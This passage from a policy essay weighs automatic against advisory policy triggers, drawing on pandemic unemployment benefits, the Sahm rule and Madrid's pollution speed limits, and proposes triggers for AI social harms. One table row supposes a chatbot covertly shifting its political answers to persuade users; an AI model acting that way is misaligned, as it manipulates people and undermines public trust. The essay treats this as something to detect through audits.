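The best argument for automatic triggers comes from the pandemic, when Congress set end dates for extra unemployment benefits instead of tying them to economic conditions. A $600 weekly supplement expired in July 2020 while legislators argued over an extension, and millions of people were due to lose their benefits at the end of December. President Trump signed an extension only on 27 December, and payments still paused while states reprogrammed their computers, according to Evermore. A rule that continued benefits until unemployment fell below a set level would have avoided the dispute over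 extensions and the gap in payments.

The Sahm rule's recession signal in 2024 is the best argument for making warnings advisory instead of having them trigger policy automatically. People who knew about immigration could see that the signal exaggerated the danger, but the rule's formula doesn't account for immigration. However, a minister can also ignore an advisory warning when the danger is real.

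Whether an alarm triggers a policy automatically should depend on how much harm the policy would do if the alarm were false. If an alarm is right 30 per cent of the time, acting on it is worthwhile only when the gain from a correct response is more than 2.3 times the loss from a mistaken one (0.7 divided by 0.3). Offering careers advice to clerks easily passes that test, so it could start automatically. Paying benefits for longer probably passes too, since few people would claim the extra payments if the alarm were false. Sending $200 billion to households, or restricting the use of AI, would need stronger evidence and a vote.

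A government could also have the policy start automatically after a warning, and let ministers or legislators stop it within 30 days if they published their reasons. Officials could still use their judgement, but the policy would go ahead if they did nothing.

### A trigger for social harm

No government appears to have a rule that triggers a response to AI's social harms, but cities already have such rules for air pollution. Madrid lowers the speed limit on its main roads when two monitoring stations in the same zone both record nitrogen dioxide above a set level for two hours in a row, and restores the usual limit when the air clears. The city acts without first working out how much of the pollution comes from cars and how much from still weather, and drivers lose little if the alarm was unnecessary. The causes of social harms linked to AI are often uncertain too, so the response should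 also be light and easy to reverse.

For emotional distress, the indicator could be the share of crisis-line callers who have talked to a chatbot about the same problem, divided by the share of adults who use chatbots for emotional support. Suppose these shares are 6 per cent and 12 per cent this year, a ratio of 0.5. If both doubled, the ratio would stay at 0.5 and no action would follow. If the callers' share rose to 12 per cent and the adults' share only to 16 per cent, the ratio would rise by half, to 0.75.

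The table gives three possible triggers. The thresholds are starting points that an observatory would have to test on real data.

| Harm | Indicator and threshold | Response | Off-switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Crisis-line ratio 50% above its first-year average for three months | Regulator reviews cases and can demand companies' own figures | Ratio below 25% above that average for six months |
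| Covert persuasion | One chatbot's answers on a political issue change sharply in weekly audits while others' don't | Company has 14 days to explain publicly | Explanation published and next four audits stable |
| Lost learning | Heavy AI users fall behind similar pupils in supervised tests two years running | Schools trial limits on AI in some classes | Gap closes, or the trial shows limits don't help |

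Each of these triggers would start an inquiry rather than take a product off the market. Drug regulators respond the same way to an unusual cluster of side-effect reports, and the evidence about chatbots is weaker. The persuasion trigger could be automatic because asking a company for an explanation takes little effort. For the other two, an expert panel should confirm the reading first, since callers may mention chatbots more often only because the news does.

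The crisis-line trigger also needs a year of readings before anyone can set its threshold. If crisis lines began asking the question in January 2027, the first year's average would be ready in early 2028, and the earliest warning could come that spring.
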